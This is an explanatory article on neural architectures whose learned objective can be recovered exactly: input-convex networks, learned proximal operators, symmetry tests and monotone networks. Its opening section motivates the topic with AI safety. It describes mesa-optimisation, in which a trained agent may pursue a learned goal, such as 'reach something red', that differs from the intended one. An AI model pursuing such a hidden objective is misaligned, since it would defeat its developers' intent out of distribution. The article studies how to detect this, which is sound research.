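# Neural networks whose learned objective can be computed exactly

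## What it means to recover a model's objective

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. For most networks, nobody can say whether the trained function minimises or maximises anything. Some architectures, however, guarantee that each output minimises or maximises a scalar function (one that returns a single number), and anyone who has the trained weights can compute that function. It is called the network's objective. Much of the theory comes from work on reconstructing photographs and medical scans, where the objective includes a score of how implausible an image is.

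Recovering a model's objective also matters for AI safety. Developers train a system to minimise a cost function they chose, but a system that searches for good answers may develop its own objective, and the two only have to agree on the training data, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in all of those mazes, so no one can tell from the agent's good behaviour there which of the two it has learned. Testing it in a maze with blue doors would settle the question, as would computing its objective from the weights, if that were possible.

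Most attempts to study a network's internals start after training. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand trained networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to work likely to help safety within about 6 to 18 months. Another approach is to build a network so that its objective is computable from the start, though this has its own drawbacks.

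### Having an objective and merely behaving

Soft thresholding, a standard rule in signal processing, moves a number one unit towards zero and returns zero if the number was already within one unit of it. So 3 becomes 2, and 0.4 becomes 0. Nothing in that recipe mentions minimisation. Yet for every input y the output is the x that minimises

½(y − x)² + |x|

and Gribonval and Nikolova (2018), in *A characterization of proximity operators*, use it as their primary example of a proximal operator: a map from a point to the minimiser of half the squared distance to that point plus a penalty. The penalty here is |x|. Someone who knows it can evaluate it at numbers the rule has never met, or put it into a different problem.

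Hubinger and colleagues point out that any system, even a bottle cap, has an objective of a sort, namely a function equal to 1 if the system does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. That function fits the behaviour perfectly but is useless. The objective recovered for soft thresholding is not trivial in this way, because the form of the problem is fixed in advance and a single penalty has to account for the outputs at all inputs. If the penalty could change with the input, every rule would have an objective of this form.

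Hubinger and colleagues call a system an "optimiser" only if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies and scores them with an explicitly represented objective. The term therefore describes the internal algorithm, not input-output behaviour. A network with a guaranteed objective need not be an optimiser in this sense. Soft thresholding, for example, computes the minimiser in a single pass without searching. The guarantee covers only the map from inputs to outputs. It says less about the internal computation than calling the network an optimiser would, but it ensures that the output is always the minimiser, which being an optimiser does not.

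### Reconstruction from noisy data

A scanner does not record an image directly. In the usual model, which Hertrich, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Regularization Functionals for Inverse Problems*, set out, the measurements are y = Hx + n, where x is the unknown image, H describes the physics of the device and n is noise. In a CT scan with X-rays from only 60 angles, many different images fit the measurements about equally well. The standard remedy is to choose the image that minimises

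D(Hx, y) + αR(x)

Here D measures the misfit to the data, the regulariser R penalises implausible images, and the number α sets the balance between them. Total variation, a classic hand-designed regulariser, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so penalises speckle.

Probability theory gives an ideal R. Let the prior p(x) be the probability distribution over clean images. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image x given the measurements y is proportional to p(y|x)p(x). The most probable image, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, therefore minimises −log p(y|x) − log p(x). With Gaussian noise, the first term is a squared misfit. The second term is the regulariser, so recovering the objective in this setting means recovering the negative logarithm of the prior. Reehorst and Schniter (2018), in *Regularization by Denoising*, identify the lack of accurate image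 priors as the practical obstacle.

The main alternative to MAP is the minimum mean squared error (MMSE) estimate, the average of all possible clean images weighted by their probability given the measurement. The two can differ a great deal. Suppose a clean signal is either −1 or +1 with equal chance, and a measurement with noise of standard deviation 1 is 0.1. The most probable clean value is +1, but the average is about 0.1, which no clean signal can equal. Fang, Buchanan and Sulam (2023), in *What's in a Prior?*, stress that a denoiser (a network that removes noise) trained in the usual way, by minimising squared error, approximates the average rather than the most probable image.

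The usual measure of accuracy, peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), also favours the average estimate, because it depends only on squared error. A network that returned the true MAP image would therefore tend to lose some PSNR even if its prior were perfect, and this bias affects any comparison of constrained and unconstrained networks by PSNR. PSNR is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the squared pixel range divided by the mean squared error, in decibels, and higher is better. A gain of ten decibels means a tenfold smaller error, and a gain of one decibel means an error about a fifth smaller. In the denoising test that Hertrich and colleagues ran, the noisy input had a PSNR of roughly 20 decibels. Total variation raised that to 27.30, and DRUNet, a large denoiser with no guaranteed objective, raised it to 29.41.

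Many reconstruction algorithms include a step that applies the proximal operator of R, which amounts to removing noise. In the popular plug-and-play approach, engineers replace this step with a good denoiser and leave R unspecified. The results are often excellent, but Fang and colleagues ask whether such a denoiser is the proximal operator of any function. If it is not, the algorithm may not be minimising any objective.

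### The symmetry test

Let f be a smooth map that takes a list of n numbers to another list of n numbers. A potential for f is a scalar function ψ whose gradient is f, and a map that has a potential is called a gradient field, or conservative field. The Jacobian of f is the n-by-n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. If f has a potential ψ, these entries are the second derivatives of ψ. The order of differentiation does not matter, so the entry in row i and column j equals the entry in row j and column i, which means the Jacobian is symmetric.

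The converse also holds when f is defined on the whole space. This is the Poincaré lemma, which *On The Hidden Biases of Flow Matching Samplers* (2025) states as follows: a continuously differentiable map is a gradient field if and only if its Jacobian is symmetric everywhere. The domain matters because a field that circles a hole, like the magnetic field around a wire, can have a symmetric Jacobian everywhere it is defined and still not be the gradient of any single potential.

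A smooth function ψ is convex if and only if its matrix of second derivatives, J, is also positive semidefinite, meaning that v·(Jv) is at least zero for every vector v. Convexity means that the straight line between any two points on the graph of ψ never dips below the graph, so every local minimum is a global one. Gribonval and Nikolova prove that a smooth map on an open convex domain is the proximal operator of some function if and only if its Jacobian is symmetric and positive semidefinite at every point.

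Two linear maps of the plane show the test at work. The first is

f(x, y) = (2x + y, x + 2y)

The Jacobian of f(x, y) = (2x + y, x + 2y) has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). This matrix is symmetric, so f is the gradient of a potential. Its eigenvalues, 1 and 3, are positive, so the potential is convex. The potential is x² + xy + y², up to an additive constant.

That potential is not yet the regulariser. By the theorem, f also returns the solution of a proximal problem, and a short calculation finds the penalty. Write the output as (u, v). Then f(x, y) is the point (u, v) that minimises

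½(x − u)² + ½(y − v)² − (u + v)²/6

For the input (1, 1) the minimum lies at (3, 3), which matches the formula for f. The potential is convex, but the penalty, −(u + v)²/6, curves downwards. Gribonval and Nikolova explain when this can happen. Jean-Jacques Moreau had shown that the proximal operators of convex penalties are those gradients of convex functions that never increase the distance between two points. If the gradient is allowed to increase distances, the penalty can be non-convex. Here f triples distances along the diagonal, so its penalty cannot be convex. Allowing non-convex penalties is useful in practice because, as Fang and colleagues note, the negative log-priors of most real data are not convex.

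The second map changes one sign:

g(x, y) = (2x + y, −x + 2y)

The Jacobian of g has rows (2, 1) and (−1, 2). It is not symmetric, so g has no potential. We can check this by going anticlockwise around the unit square from the origin and integrating the component of the map along the direction of travel. For a gradient field, the integral is the net change in the potential, which is zero because the path ends where it began. For f, the four sides contribute 1, 2, −2 and −1, which sum to zero. For g, they contribute 1, 0, −2 and −1, which sum to −2, so g cannot be the gradient of any scalar function.

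The map g is not a gradient because it contains a rotation. It is the sum of (2x, 2y), which is the gradient of x² + y², and (y, −x), which turns every vector through a right angle. Combettes (2018), in *Monotone Operator Theory in Convex Optimization*, describes this split for matrices in general, where the symmetric part is a gradient and the antisymmetric part is the remainder. Discarding the remainder therefore leaves a gradient when the map is linear. This does not work for a nonlinear network, because the symmetric parts of its Jacobian at different points need not together form the Jacobian of any map. *Learning Cocoercive Conservative Denoisers via Helmholtz Decomposition for Poisson Inverse Problems* (2025) states this limitation and instead penalises the difference between the Jacobian and its transpose during training, which encourages the network to have a potential but does not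 guarantee one.

Passing the Jacobian symmetry test shows that a model has some objective, but not that this objective is the intended one. Reehorst and Schniter show that exact MAP and exact MMSE denoisers both have symmetric Jacobians, but Fang and colleagues warn that treating an MMSE denoiser as a proximal operator may yield a prior drastically different from the true one.

### Two meanings of "monotone"

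The map g has no objective, but it is a monotone operator, a property that optimisation theorists value. This means that the inner product of the difference between any two inputs and the difference between their outputs is never negative. If two inputs differ by (a, b), their outputs under g differ by (2a + b, −a + 2b), and the inner product is 2a² + 2b². Combettes traces the idea of monotone operators to three independent papers of 1960 and uses rotations like the one inside g to show that a monotone operator need not be a gradient. Rockafellar described the difference exactly. Monotonicity is an inequality about pairs of points, while the gradient of a convex function must satisfy a corresponding inequality around every closed chain of points, however long.

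In work on credit scoring and other regulated decisions, "monotone" usually means that the output never falls when a chosen input rises. Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, uses the word this way for risk scores and notes that the operator sense is separate. *A Complement to Neural Networks for Anisotropic Inelasticity at Finite Strains* (2025) applies the same idea to networks with several outputs, where no output may decrease when any input increases. The two senses coincide on the real line, but in higher dimensions neither implies the other. For example, a map that swaps its two inputs is monotone in this sense but is not a monotone operator.

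| Map | Potential | Monotone operator | No output falls when an input rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2x + y, x + 2y) | x² + xy + y², convex | Yes | Yes |
| (2x + y, −x + 2y) | None | Yes | No |
| (y, x) | xy, not convex | No | Yes |

Below, "monotone network" always refers to the order of inputs and outputs, and "monotone operator" to the inner product.

### Three grades of recovery

"Recovering the objective" can mean different things, and people often treat a claim about one as if it established another. Suppose a trained network contains the earlier potential x² + xy + y², restricted to positive x and y.

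Someone might be able to obtain the objective's value at any chosen point, for example 3 at (1, 1) and 7 at (1, 2), without seeing a formula. Learned proximal networks, which are gradients of networks with a convex output, offer this level of recovery. *Learning Affine-Equivariant Proximal Operators* (2026) restates the result that one can evaluate the regulariser at any point by solving a strongly convex problem, which has exactly one solution. An analyst can use these values to rank two images or check whether a strange input scores suspiciously well. But an image has many thousands of pixels, and a value for each image does not by itself explain what makes images score well.

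A symbolic form of the objective is more informative than its values alone. The formula x² + xy + y² shows that the two inputs interact, which an analyst with only values would have to work out from many queries. Ma, Liang and Li (2026) aim for a symbolic form in *Behavior Learning (BL)*. They build networks from blocks that each represent a utility maximisation problem, the economist's model of a person who picks the best option within a budget. After training a single block on Boston housing data, they wrote it out as the problem of a representative buyer, with separate terms for preferences, budget and beliefs. Larger models are harder to read, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the simplified blocks of their deeper versions support a more qualitative reading.

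The weakest grade is knowing only the direction of each effect, for example that the function rises when x or y rises. This is true of x + y, xy and many other functions. In Tan's setting, a lender would know that greater exposure never lowers a borrower's risk score, but not how much one kind of exposure counts relative to another. This may be enough for a regulator, but not for someone who wants to know how much of one thing a system would give up to get another.

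### Four views and two questions

Researchers disagree about how much structure to impose. Advocates of exact recovery want every output to be provably the solution of an optimisation problem, and use convex networks and proximal operators to achieve this. Others would fix the form of the objective in advance, as a monotone score or an explicit utility problem, so that people can understand the objective as well as evaluate it. A third group asks only for an energy function, a scalar score that is low for outputs the model treats as likely or good and that need not be convex. A fourth group would leave the network unconstrained, and can point to popular denoisers that perform well even though, as Reehorst and Schniter found, no such objective exists for them.

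The choice among these views depends partly on the accuracy lost and the computing time needed, and also on whether methods developed for images can expose the preferences of agents. Dai and Du (2026) provide a formal link in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, where they treat an agent's rewards as energies with the sign reversed, and planning as a search for low-energy action sequences. An agent's policy, its rule for the probability of each action in each state, could then in principle reveal the reward behind it. Whether anyone can build a capable agent for which this works in practice is a much harder question.

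## The case for exact recovery with convex networks and proximal operators

The architecture of a convex network guarantees that it has an objective. As long as certain weights are non-negative, the network's output is a convex function of its input, the gradient of that output is a proximal operator, and a short formula gives the regulariser. These properties hold before and throughout training. A training penalty cannot provide the same guarantee because it acts only at the training inputs.

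*Input Convex Neural Networks* (Amos, Xu and Kolter, 2016) introduced the architecture and proposed making predictions by minimising the network's output. Fang and colleagues use the gradient of such a network as a denoiser, then recover the regulariser from that denoiser.

### A network that is convex for every allowed setting of its weights

An input-convex neural network (ICNN) takes a list of numbers y and computes a single number ψ(y) in layers:

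z₁ = g(V₁y + b₁)

zₖ = g(Wₖzₖ₋₁ + Vₖy + bₖ), for k = 2, …, K

ψ(y) = w·z_K + b

Each zₖ is a list of hidden values. Training adjusts the matrices V and W, the vector w and the offsets b. The network applies the activation g, a fixed function of one number, to every entry of a list. An ordinary network could use the same equations, but Amos and colleagues also require the entries of w and every Wₖ to be non-negative, and g to be convex and non-decreasing. The entries of V and the offsets can have either sign.

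The proof that ψ is convex needs two facts. The first is that a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex. A convex function lies on or below the line segment between any two points of its graph, and both addition and scaling by a non-negative number preserve this property.

The second is that if p is convex and g is convex and non-decreasing, then g(p(y)) is convex. At a point between two inputs, p is at most the corresponding weighted average of its values at those inputs. Since g is non-decreasing, g(p(y)) at that point is at most g of this average. Since g is convex, g of this average is at most the same weighted average of g(p(y)) at the two inputs.

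The rest of the proof is by induction. The entries of V₁y + b₁ are affine in y and therefore convex, so the entries of z₁ are convex too. If the entries of zₖ₋₁ are convex, then so are those of Wₖzₖ₋₁, by the first fact. They stay convex after adding Vₖy + bₖ, and after applying g, by the second fact. The output is another non-negative combination, so ψ is convex. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) gives the same induction, except that it requires the first activation only to be convex, because that activation acts on an affine function.

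Both conditions are needed. The function exp(−t) is convex but decreasing, and applying it to the convex function y² gives a bell curve, which is not convex. A negative weight in w or W can make a convex hidden unit's contribution concave.

Soft thresholding, the rule that moves a number one unit towards zero, is the gradient of a very small network of this kind. Take g(t) = ½max(t, 0)², two hidden units and output weights of 1:

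ψ(y) = ½max(y − 1, 0)² + ½max(−y − 1, 0)²

This equals ½max(|y| − 1, 0)², and its derivative is soft thresholding. If the second output weight becomes −1, the derivative becomes max(|y| − 1, 0), which falls from 2 to 1 as y rises from −3 to −2. Gribonval and Nikolova prove that a function of one number is the proximal operator of some penalty if and only if it never decreases, so the new derivative is not the proximal operator of any penalty.

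The terms Vₖy feed the input directly into the deeper layers. They would be redundant in an ordinary network with the common activation max(t, 0), known as ReLU, because a layer can pass y forward as max(y, 0) − max(−y, 0). An ICNN does not allow the weight of −1 that this requires, so Amos and colleagues connect the input to every layer.

These connections also help to explain why the constraint leaves so much freedom. Any smooth convex function is the upper envelope of its tangent planes, and a network can assemble an envelope one plane at a time. If m(y) is the maximum of the planes so far and h(y) is the next one, then

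max(m, h) = max(m − h, 0) + h

Here m has a weight of 1, and h, which appears with both signs, comes directly from the input. *Learning Difference-of-Convex Regularizers for Inverse Problems* (2025) cites a result that ICNNs can approximate any convex function of bounded steepness on a closed, bounded region. The result as cited gives no upper bound on the network size needed.

The constraint is easy to enforce in practice. Hertrich and colleagues describe either resetting negative weights to zero after every training step or storing each weight as a square or an exponential, so that it cannot become negative. Convolutions, the standard building block of image networks, cause no difficulty because they are linear. However, *Learning Affine-Equivariant Proximal Operators* notes that normalisation steps, which are also standard, stop the resulting map from being the gradient of a convex function.

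### Making predictions by minimising the network

Amos and colleagues use an ICNN as an energy function. The network takes an input x and a candidate output y, and the prediction is the y with the lowest energy. The network is itself the objective, so the objective doesn't have to be recovered. Convexity prevents a minimisation algorithm from getting stuck in a poor local minimum.

Amos and colleagues argue that a network that is convex only in y can still make complicated predictions, because the prediction is the minimising y, which can depend on x in a complicated way. For example, (y − sin x)² is convex in y for every x, and its minimiser is sin x. They prove that a network which is convex in y but unrestricted in x can represent any ordinary feedforward network with the same number of layers. They also apply these networks to agents, where choosing the best action is a convex problem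 if the negative of an action's estimated long-run reward is convex in the action.

The drawback is that every prediction requires solving an optimisation problem. With ReLU activations, this problem can be written as a linear programme, but Amos and colleagues consider that impractical because it has a variable for every hidden unit. They instead use a few passes through the network to find a reasonably accurate solution. The output is therefore only close to the minimiser of the objective, even though the objective itself is fully explicit.

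Fang and colleagues make the opposite trade-off. Their learned proximal network (LPN) uses backpropagation to compute f = ∇ψ, the gradient of an ICNN. One evaluation gives the exact minimiser of a proximal problem, but the regulariser in that problem is implicit, and finding it takes extra work.

Some networks called "learned proximal networks" lack this guarantee. *Learned iterative networks* (2025) uses the name for reconstruction networks that replace the proximal operator with an unconstrained learned component, and notes that this component need not be the proximal operator of any function.

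### Why the gradient of a convex function is a proximal operator

Moreau's theorem on convex penalties, from 1965, requires a map f to be the gradient of a convex function ψ and never to increase distances. (Where ψ has a corner, f may take any of the slopes that fit under the corner.) Gribonval and Nikolova show that dropping the condition on distances gives the proximal operators of all penalties, convex or not. For continuous maps their theorem is especially simple:

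A continuous map on an open set is the proximal operator of some penalty if and only if it is the gradient of a convex, differentiable function.

The main argument is short, and it also produces the recovery formula. Start with a penalty R and expand the square in the proximal problem:

½|y − x|² + R(x) = ½|y|² − [y·x − ½|x|² − R(x)]

The term ½|y|² does not depend on x, so minimising the left side means maximising the bracket. Let ψ(y) be the largest value that the bracket can take. For a fixed x, the bracket is a linear function of y plus a constant, and a maximum of such functions is convex, so ψ is convex. If f(y) is the maximiser, then

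ψ(y) = y·f(y) − ½|f(y)|² − R(f(y))

Now move the input from y to another point y′ but keep f(y) as the candidate output. The bracket changes by (y′ − y)·f(y), and ψ(y′) is at least as large as the result:

ψ(y′) ≥ ψ(y) + (y′ − y)·f(y)

So a plane with slope f(y) touches ψ at y and never rises above ψ. Wherever ψ is differentiable, that slope must be the gradient of ψ. This proves that continuous proximal operators are gradients of convex functions.

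Learned networks need the converse. Start with a convex ψ, set f = ∇ψ, and rearrange the earlier equation to define R:

R(f(y)) = y·f(y) − ½|f(y)|² − ψ(y)

Let R be infinite at any point that f never outputs. We then only need to show that, for the input y, no other output f(z) does better than f(y). If x = f(z), the bracket equals ψ(z) + (y − z)·f(z), which is the height at y of the plane tangent to ψ at z. A convex function is never below its tangent planes, so this height is at most ψ(y), which is the value of the bracket for f(y). So f(y) is a minimiser. If two inputs share an output, applying the tangent inequality in both directions shows that the formula gives the same R for both.

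This second half relies only on the convexity of ψ, which the ICNN guarantees, so the result covers every network with allowed weights, including a badly trained one. Fang and colleagues add that the activation should be smooth, so that the gradient exists everywhere and is well-behaved. They use softplus, (1/β)log(1 + exp(βt)), a rounded version of ReLU that becomes sharper as β grows.

### The formula on two thresholding rules

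For soft thresholding, ψ(y) = ½max(|y| − 1, 0)². The input 3 gives the output 2 and the potential ψ(3) = 2, so

R(2) = 3 × 2 − ½ × 2² − 2 = 2

The same calculation works for every positive output x, which comes from the input x + 1, so R(x) = (x + 1)x − ½x² − ½x² = x. By symmetry, R(x) = −x for negative outputs, and every input between −1 and 1 gives R(0) = 0. The calculation therefore recovers R(x) = |x|, the penalty that defines soft thresholding, using only the rule and its potential.

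Gribonval and Nikolova also examine soft thresholding with its output multiplied by a constant. Doubling the output doubles the potential, which remains convex, so the new rule also has a penalty, R(x) = |x| − x²/4.

| Input | Soft thresholding: output | Its penalty there | Doubled rule: output | Its penalty there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 | −3 |

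The two rules have very different objectives, even though both set small inputs to zero and their graphs differ only in steepness. The first rule's penalty always grows with the size of the output, whereas the second's peaks at an output of 2 and then falls without limit, so beyond that point it favours larger outputs. Someone comparing inputs with outputs could easily miss this difference, which is a good argument for recovering the objective.

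The doubled rule increases distances, so by Moreau's theorem its penalty cannot be convex. The formula still limits how far from convex a penalty can be, because it implies that R(x) + ½|x|² is the maximum over y of x·y − ψ(y), and a maximum of linear functions of x is convex. So R may curve downwards, but on the outputs of a continuous network defined everywhere, it never curves down more than ½|x|² curves up.

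Gribonval and Nikolova give a sharper version. If f never stretches distances by more than a factor L, then R(x) + ½(1 − 1/L)|x|² is convex. When L = 1, the extra term vanishes and R must be convex, as in Moreau's theorem. The doubled rule has L = 2, so the extra term is x²/4, which exactly cancels the −x²/4 in |x| − x²/4.

Fang and colleagues need this freedom for images. When they gradually blended one handwritten digit into another, the value of a trained LPN's regulariser rose and then fell. A blend of two digits does not look like a digit, so a good regulariser should have a higher value there than at either original. A convex regulariser cannot, because its value along a line segment never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends.

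### Evaluating the regulariser at a chosen image

The formula gives R at the network's outputs, but an analyst will usually have a particular image x in mind. The task is then to find an input y for which f(y) = x. Because f is the gradient of ψ, such a y is a point where the gradient of

ψ(y) − x·y

is zero. This function is convex in y, so every such point is a global minimum and standard solvers can look for it.

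Without a further adjustment, there may be many solutions or none. Soft thresholding sends the whole interval from −1 to 1 to zero. Hard thresholding, which sets numbers smaller than 1 in size to zero and leaves the rest alone, never outputs 0.5. A rule that skips some outputs does not determine the penalty at those outputs. Gribonval and Nikolova derive hard thresholding from a flat penalty of ½ on every non-zero number, but changing the penalty to |x| − x²/2, or anything larger, for non-zero numbers smaller than 1 in size would give the same rule.

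Fang and colleagues resolve both difficulties by adding a small quadratic term, (α/2)|y|² with α > 0, to the potential, which adds a term αy to the denoiser. The potential is now strongly convex, curving upwards by at least α in every direction, so the function to minimise has exactly one minimiser for every x. Every point is therefore the network's output for exactly one input. This determines R everywhere up to an additive constant, so only differences between its values are meaningful.

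After finding the minimiser ŷ, the analyst computes

R(x) = x·ŷ − ½|x|² − ψ(ŷ) − (α/2)|ŷ|²

The same solution gives the slope of the regulariser. Hertrich and colleagues state that ∇R(x) = f⁻¹(x) − x, where f⁻¹(x) is the input that the network maps to x. In soft thresholding, the output 2 comes from the input 3, and the difference of 1 is the slope of |x| at 2. For an image, the difference has one entry per pixel and shows which small changes would raise the penalty fastest.

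The quadratic term slightly changes the denoiser and therefore its regulariser. For soft thresholding, the regulariser's value at 2 falls from 2 to about 1.955 if α = 0.01, and changes by less than 0.00001 if α is one millionth. The recovered regulariser is still exact for the network in use, provided that this network includes the term. Fang and colleagues set α to 0.01 for handwritten digits and to one millionth for CT scans and photographs of faces.

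A very small α barely disturbs the denoiser, but it weakens the worst-case guarantee for the recovered value. A solver stops at some approximate ŷ, where the network's output misses x by a small distance r. The recovered value is then never too high, because R is a maximum over y, and a standard inequality for strongly convex functions limits the shortfall to r²/(2α). If r is 0.001, the error is at most 0.00005 when α is 0.01, but the bound rises to 0.5 when α is one millionth. The true error is smaller where ψ itself curves upwards. Fang and colleagues also tried minimising |f(y) − x|² directly and found that it worked well on several datasets, although that problem is not convex in general.

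Engineers usually train LPNs on small patches, then slide them across a large image and average the overlapping results. This averaging can break the guarantee that the map is a proximal operator. If pixels near the edge lie in fewer patches than the others, dividing each pixel's total by its own count generally makes the Jacobian asymmetric, and the map is then not the proximal operator of any objective. Hertrich and colleagues solve this by padding the image with enough zeros that every pixel lies in the same number of patches. The combined map is then the gradient of a scaled sum of convex functions, and so is again a proximal operator.

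### Convergence in plug-and-play reconstruction

A plug-and-play algorithm is not guaranteed to converge if its denoiser has no corresponding regulariser. With an LPN as the denoiser, the algorithm is an ordinary optimisation method for a known type of problem.

The simplest version is proximal gradient descent, which *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors* (2025) uses with LPNs for CT scans. Write m for the measurements, since y already stands for the network's input, and H, as before, for the physics of the scanner. Each iteration replaces the current image x with

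f(x − ηHᵀ(Hx − m))

The inner expression moves the image a step of size η towards a better fit with the measurements, and the network then denoises the result. Because f is a proximal operator, the new image is the x′ that minimises

(1/2η)|x′ − x|² + (x′ − x)·Hᵀ(Hx − m) + R(x′)/η

Let ‖HᵀH‖ be the largest eigenvalue of HᵀH. If η is less than 1/‖HᵀH‖, then the first two terms, plus the misfit at x, are never smaller than the misfit at x′. Each iteration therefore minimises an upper bound on

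½|Hx′ − m|² + R(x′)/η

and the bound is tight at the current image. It follows that the objective cannot rise from one iteration to the next.

As a one-number example, let H = 1, m = 3 and η = ½, and use soft thresholding as the denoiser. The iterates start at 0 and move to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, approaching 1. The objective, ½(x − 3)² + 2|x|, falls from 4.5 towards its minimum of 4 at x = 1.

A falling objective does not guarantee convergence. With the doubled rule in place of soft thresholding, the iterates are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on without end. The objective for positive x is now 4.5 − x, so every step lowers it, but it has no minimum. A convergence proof must rule out regularisers like this one.

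Fang and colleagues show that R rises to infinity in every direction for LPNs with softplus activations and α between 0 and 1. This happens because the slope of a softplus network is bounded, so for very large inputs the term αy dominates and the denoiser shrinks them. They also show that R satisfies the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz inequality, which prevents an objective from flattening so gradually near a critical point that the iterates never converge. Both properties hold for any values of the trained weights.

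Under these conditions, and with η below 1/‖HᵀH‖, their theorem guarantees that the images converge to a critical point of the objective, where the slope is zero. They prove a similar result for ADMM, an algorithm that alternates between fitting the measurements and denoising. This result requires a linear measurement process and a parameter ρ greater than ‖HᵀH‖, where ρ replaces 1/η as the weight on R. The result for proximal gradient descent extends to many non-linear measurement processes, with a suitable limit on the step size.

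One of the best arguments for exactness is that it makes convergence easier to guarantee. Fang and colleagues point out that convergence proofs for general denoisers usually assume a limit on how much the network can increase the distance between two inputs. This limit is hard to check, and hard to enforce without making the denoiser worse. With a learned proximal network (LPN), an engineer only has to choose an activation, a value of α and a step size.

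Since R can be non-convex, however, a critical point need not be the best image, or even a local minimum. The conditions also require the weight on R to exceed ‖HᵀH‖, which limits how weak the regularisation can be. Weakening it further requires a network trained on less noise, since the noise level in training scales the regulariser. Fang and colleagues trained two networks for face images at different noise levels and chose the better one for each deblurring task.

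### Having a regulariser and having the right one

A network with random non-negative weights also has a regulariser R, and the same procedure recovers it. Exactness here means that R exists, the network's output minimises the corresponding proximal problem, and anyone can compute R to solver precision. Whether R is the negative logarithm of the true prior depends on the data and the training.

Fang and colleagues tested the difference on a case with a known answer. They drew numbers from a Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−|x|), and added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The ideal regulariser is |x|, up to a constant, and the ideal denoiser is soft thresholding. They trained small LPNs, with four layers of 50 units each, using several measures of error.

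Training on squared error gave a network that approximated the average clean value, as the theory predicts, and training on absolute error gave one that approximated the median. Both networks were exact proximal operators, but neither had |x| as its regulariser. The recovered function came close to |x| only with a loss called proximal matching, which rewards outputs very near the clean value. Fang and colleagues could see these failures by plotting each recovered regulariser against the correct one. For real images there is no correct curve to plot, but an analyst can still check whether the regulariser ranks images sensibly, which is impossible with a denoiser that has no regulariser.

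## The case for building in the form of the objective with monotone and utility-maximising networks

An analyst can evaluate the regulariser of a learned proximal network at any image, but only one image at a time, and without an explanation of the value. A lender or a hospital usually wants to know in advance how a score will respond to a higher income or blood pressure, including in cases that nobody has tried. This is why one might fix the form of the function before training. Monotone networks fix only the direction of each input's effect. Ma and colleagues go much further by building networks from utilities, budgets and beliefs. These networks can be interpreted in far more detail, but the interpretations are less reliable.

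### How a network can guarantee the direction of an effect

The simplest monotone network keeps every weight non-negative and uses activations that never decrease. Raising an input then cannot lower any hidden value, so it cannot lower the output. An input that should lower the output enters with its sign reversed. Unlike an input-convex network, this network does not need convex activations, so its output can level off or follow an S-shaped curve.

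A lattice network instead stores a value at each corner of a grid and interpolates between them. With two inputs between 0 and 1, there are four corners. If the values are 0 at (0, 0), 2 at (1, 0), 1 at (0, 1) and 5 at (1, 1), the output rises with the first input because 2 is more than 0 and 5 is more than 1, and with the second because 1 is more than 0 and 5 is more than 2. A training algorithm can therefore guarantee that the output rises with each input by enforcing inequalities like these between neighbouring corners. But the number of corners doubles with every input, and 20 inputs would need more than a million, so practical designs combine many small lattices.

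It is also possible to start from an ordinary network h and limit its steepness. Suppose that h never changes faster than a rate L when any single input changes. Then

h(x) + L(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

never falls when an input rises, because the linear term at least cancels the steepest possible descent. The slope in each input lies somewhere between 0 and 2L.

All three constructions do not fix the trade-offs between inputs. For example, x^0.3 · y^0.7 and x^0.7 · y^0.3 both rise with each input, with diminishing returns to each. Both have the Cobb–Douglas form that economists use for production and utility. Where x and y are equal, an extra unit of y is worth about 2.3 units of x under the first function and about 0.43 under the second.

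Knowing only the sign of each input's effect also lets an analyst rank two loan applicants only if one is better on every input. If ten inputs vary independently, that happens for one random pair in 512. For every other pair, the ranking depends on the sizes of the effects, which the analyst has to get by querying the trained network, much as with a learned proximal network.

### Shape-Preserving Networks

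Suau, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Shape-Preserving Networks*, extend the guarantee from direction to curvature. They build the slope of the function first and then integrate it. For a function of one input that should rise with diminishing returns, they use

U(x) = b₀ + ∫₀ˣ softplus(b₁ − ∫₀ᵗ softplus(g(s)) ds) dt

Here g is an unconstrained neural network. Softplus is always positive, so the inner integral grows with t and the slope of U shrinks. The outer softplus keeps that slope above zero. Replacing the inner integral with g(t) gives a function that rises but can bend either way.

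The full network adds up one such term for each input and one for each pair of inputs that interact. Its designer can also fix the sign of each interaction. Suau and colleagues approximate the integrals by sums on a grid and add a correction where a pair term would otherwise break a guarantee. The architecture has no terms for interactions among three or more inputs.

The constraints help most outside the training range. In tests on known functions, Suau and colleagues trained networks on the middle half of the range and tested them on the rest. For log(x + 1), the constrained network's mean squared error outside the training range was 0.0033, compared with 0.0402 for an ordinary network of similar size. Inside the training range, the two networks' errors were almost equal.

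Suau and colleagues also predicted the power that a supercomputer's cooling plant would draw from the outside temperature and the computing load, using about 690,000 readings. The constrained network's mean squared error was about 3% higher than the ordinary network's. But in 14% of the cases checked, the ordinary network predicted that power would fall as temperature rose, and in 21% it predicted that power would fall as load rose. Suau and colleagues attribute the ordinary network's slightly better fit to its having learned to reproduce a shutdown of nearly four hours. A rough calculation suggests that this explains only about half of the gap, so the constraints probably reduced accuracy a little elsewhere too.

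In the last test, a planner used each network as its model of a pendulum that it had to swing upright. The planner scored −403.1 with the constrained network, almost the same as with the true physics (−402.8), and −682.5 with the ordinary network. This is impressive, but the designers had built a lot of correct physics into the constrained network. Its structure ensured that gravity and torque contribute separately, and that gravity pulls symmetrically to either side and exerts no torque when the pendulum is vertical.

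The pendulum also shows that a monotone network is not necessarily a recovered objective. The network only predicted what would happen next, and the planner's objective was a reward that came with the task. A monotone score becomes an objective when a person or program chooses actions to raise it.

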